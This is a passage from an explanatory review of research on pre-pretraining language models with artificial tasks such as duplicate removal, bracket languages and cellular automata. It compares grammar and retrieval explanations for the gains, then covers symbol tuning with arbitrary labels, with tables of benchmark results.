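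Wu, Li and Liang, in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, also published in 2022, asked how simple the artificial task could be. They measured how much of the benefit of natural-text pretraining each task provided:

share = (score after artificial data − score from random start) / (score after natural text − score from random start)

In summarising news articles, for example, a model scored 18.9 from a random start, 35.8 after pre-training on natural text and 32.8 after pre-training on duplicate removal. Duplicate removal therefore gave 82% of the gain from natural text (13.9 of 16.9 points). Over six tasks, this share averaged 65%, almost as much as the 67% from a more complex set of tasks modelled on logical reasoning. Pre-training on copying the input gave an average of 46%.

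Some of this benefit came from the scale of the network's starting parameters rather than from a learned skill. Wu and colleagues recorded the mean and spread of the parameters in each part of a trained network, then gave a new network random parameters with the same means and spreads. This provided 39% of the benefit of training on natural text. They also found that 10,000 training steps on Wikipedia helped more than 10,000 steps on duplicate removal, so the artificial task saved no computation.

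Later work suggests that better-scaled initial parameters do not fully explain the benefit of training on artificial tasks. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) shuffled the parameters within each layer of small models that had trained on such tasks. This kept the parameters' values but destroyed their arrangement, and accuracy dropped sharply.

### A grammatical explanation

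Hu and colleagues proposed that artificial languages help by preparing a model for grammar. In "The keys that the man found are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" across an intervening clause, much as a closing bracket has to match an opening one across other brackets. They predicted that the best language would have this hierarchical structure and that transformers could learn it well enough to handle longer strings. To judge the second condition, they used C-RASP, a restricted programming language. If a C-RASP program can recognise a language, some transformer can too.

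The study compared four languages by training models with 160 million parameters first on one of the languages, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. *k*-Shuffle Dyck, which is both hierarchical and definable in C-RASP, lowered the error on web text the most. *k*-Dyck, which is hierarchical but beyond C-RASP, came second. Both did better than a first phase of natural text. Repeated strings such as "123123", which meet neither condition, raised the error, as did random strings. Too much training on brackets was also harmful.

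Hu and colleagues tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Training first on any of the four artificial languages improved the score, while training first on natural text did not.

The researchers also removed half of a model's attention heads, keeping those that mattered most for matching brackets. After training on English, the model predicted text and judged grammar better with these heads than with a random half. It was evidently still using what it had learned from brackets, but not necessarily for grammar, since heads that find matching brackets could help find anything earlier in a text.

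In the largest experiment, a model with a billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to match an ordinary model trained on 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. But 1.63 billion tokens is very little for a model of that size, and the early advantage might have disappeared with more training.

### Testing the benefit at larger scale

In September 2026, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, with models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the web collection C4 and three mixtures of web text, code and mathematics that developers have used for open models. The standard run had a first phase of about 1 billion tokens, followed by 21 billion tokens of natural text. The table shows by how many points *k*-Shuffle Dyck changed the average score on ten benchmarks.

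| Natural text | 500 million parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | +0.3 | +2.2 | +1.3 |
| SmolLM3 mixture | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| OLMo3 mixture | +0.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Marin mixture | +1.4 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Average | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Average with ordinary text in the first phase | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The last row shows that extra training alone explains little of the gain. Most of the figures come from single runs, but when Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the 3-billion-parameter Marin experiment with different random seeds, the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

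The overall score gives equal weight to four groups of benchmarks, one of which contains only LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LAMBADA improved more than any other group at every size, but the other three groups also improved in most comparisons.

The OLMo3 mixture showed no gain at 1 or 3 billion parameters, and Yamaguchi and colleagues could not explain why. They suspected that code and mathematics might already teach the same skills as brackets, so they raised the share of mathematics in the Marin mixture from 1.3% to 17%. The gain stayed at about 2 points. Removing all the web text, leaving only code and mathematics, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. But more than three quarters of the OLMo3 mixture is web text, so a lack of web text doesn't explain why OLMo3 showed no gain.

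Longer training did not remove the benefit. After 100 billion tokens, the pre-pretrained models with 3 billion parameters scored 1.6 points higher than the ordinary models on C4 and 1.2 points higher on Marin. On Marin, the pre-pretrained model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary model scored only 62.0 after 84 billion. Pre-pretraining on about 1 billion tokens of brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of natural text. On C4, the saving was always less than 21 billion tokens. For models with 7 billion parameters, the gain averaged 0.6 points over a run of 75.5 billion tokens.

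Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens from cellular automata, then on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without the automaton tokens. It also reached that model's final perplexity with about five eighths of the tokens. The improvements were less consistent on reasoning tests, which they ran on smaller models. When a model had 32 attempts at each school arithmetic problem, the share it solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

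### Retrieval instead of grammar

If brackets help by teaching grammar, models pre-pretrained on them should be better at judging whether sentences are grammatical. Scores on BLiMP, a test of this ability, rose in nine of Yamaguchi and colleagues' 12 comparisons, but only one gain was larger than the score's variation between checkpoints (saved versions of a model at different stages of training). The benchmark average rose by more than its own variation in ten comparisons. At the end of the 100-billion-token run on C4, the pre-pretrained model was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks but 15.5 points behind on BLiMP.

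Training on an artificial language first still helped when the models and datasets were much larger, but the explanation for the benefit no longer held. A designer who chose a first-phase language for its resemblance to English grammar would be relying on that explanation.

Yamaguchi and colleagues propose that the models learn to retrieve information from far back in a text. They tested this with passages that contain the same list of nouns twice. A model that can find the first list can easily predict the second. Training on *k*-Shuffle Dyck reduced the error in all 12 comparisons, and seven of the reductions were larger than their variation between checkpoints. The benchmarks that improved most consistently also require information from earlier in a passage.

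The table compares several first phases of training for models with 3 billion parameters. Changes are averaged over the four kinds of natural text, and a negative number in the last column is an improvement.

| First phase | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Error on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
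| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Ordinary text | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.021 |
| Duplicate removal | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Cellular automata have no nested structure but helped about as much as brackets. Ordinary text improved grammar slightly more than *k*-Shuffle Dyck did but hardly changed the benchmark scores. Both results are evidence against grammar as the cause of the gains. The three tasks that worked all require a model to find a particular earlier position, such as an opening bracket or the same part of the previous grid. Removing duplicates only requires a model to know which symbols it has already seen, according to Yamaguchi and colleagues.

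Other studies link artificial tasks to retrieval. Jiang and colleagues gave two-layer transformers 30 pairs of symbols and asked for the partner of one symbol. Accuracy rose from about 10% to 98% if the models had first trained on nested brackets. Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token, which a model can use to copy the token that followed it. Models trained on cellular automata had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models. Untrained models are a weak comparison because training on ordinary text also produces such heads.

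The evidence for retrieval is incomplete. In one of the three repeated Marin runs, the error on repeated lists rose slightly, but the benchmark score still improved by 1.9 points. The test also averages the error over the whole passage, not just the second list, so a model that got better at predicting text in general would also improve on it. Hu and colleagues' repeated strings seem to require this kind of retrieval, but training on them made the model worse.

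### The disagreement over duplicate removal

Wu and colleagues found duplicate removal almost as good as any other artificial task they tried, and Jiang and colleagues found that it helped small models learn both English and Java code. But in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, it lowered performance by 7.2 points.

The same task took very different forms in the two 2026 studies. Jiang and colleagues used sequences of at most 128 tokens, reset the embeddings afterwards, and trained the model only on the output, not on the random input. After as few as 2 million tokens of simple tasks like this one, a model could match ordinary training on C4 with 45% less text. Yamaguchi and colleagues used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, kept the embeddings, and trained on every token for about a billion tokens, roughly 500 times as many. Since Hu and colleagues found that too much training on brackets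 does harm, the amount of training alone might explain the loss.

The scores of the models that began with duplicate removal also swung by several points between checkpoints, which suggests unstable training. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that a useful task must involve retrieval. Training the same large model on 2 million, 20 million and 200 million tokens of duplicate removal would help settle this.

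The findings also conflict on which parts of the network the benefit comes from. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage, while resetting the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, worked better for web text. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for natural language, where keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best. The studies used different artificial tasks, so both results may be right for their own data.

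### Symbol tuning

Unlike pre-pretraining, which happens before a model has seen any natural text, *symbol tuning* is applied to a trained model. It is meant to make the model rely on the context instead of on familiar words. When a prompt contains film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative", a model can recognise the task from the labels and ignore the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed this shortcut by leaving out the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary ones such as "foo" and "bar". The model could then work out the task only by comparing the examples. This is per-sequence renaming applied only to the labels, since the reviews stay in English.

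They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained to follow instructions, on 22 collections of classification problems. Each prompt had two to ten examples of each class, with labels drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. They then tested the models on 11 other collections, using arbitrary labels that had not appeared in tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

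| Parameters | With instructions and meaningful labels | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9% → 57.6% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| 62 billion | 74.3% → 75.5% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
| 540 billion | 82.2% → 84.4% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

All three models got better at learning from examples alone, but the smallest got worse at ordinary prompts, where a label's meaning is useful. Here the argument from Schwartz and Stanovsky applies, that a model needs defaults to fall back on. Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning a small model may override what it learned earlier.

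In a harder test, the prompts labeled every positive review negative and every negative one positive. Before symbol tuning, the models mostly ignored the examples and followed the labels' usual meanings, so they scored far below chance. After tuning, they relied less on the usual meanings, and their accuracy rose by 26.5 to 34 points. But on average they still scored only about chance, so they didn't reliably follow the examples.

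The tuning also helped with problems unlike any in its data. In one set of puzzles, the model gets lists of numbers before and after a change, such as deleting the last number, and must apply the same change to a new list. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 11.1 for the 62-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the largest. These figures are a poor guide to how much a current model would benefit, because larger models gained less and models have improved a great deal since 2023.
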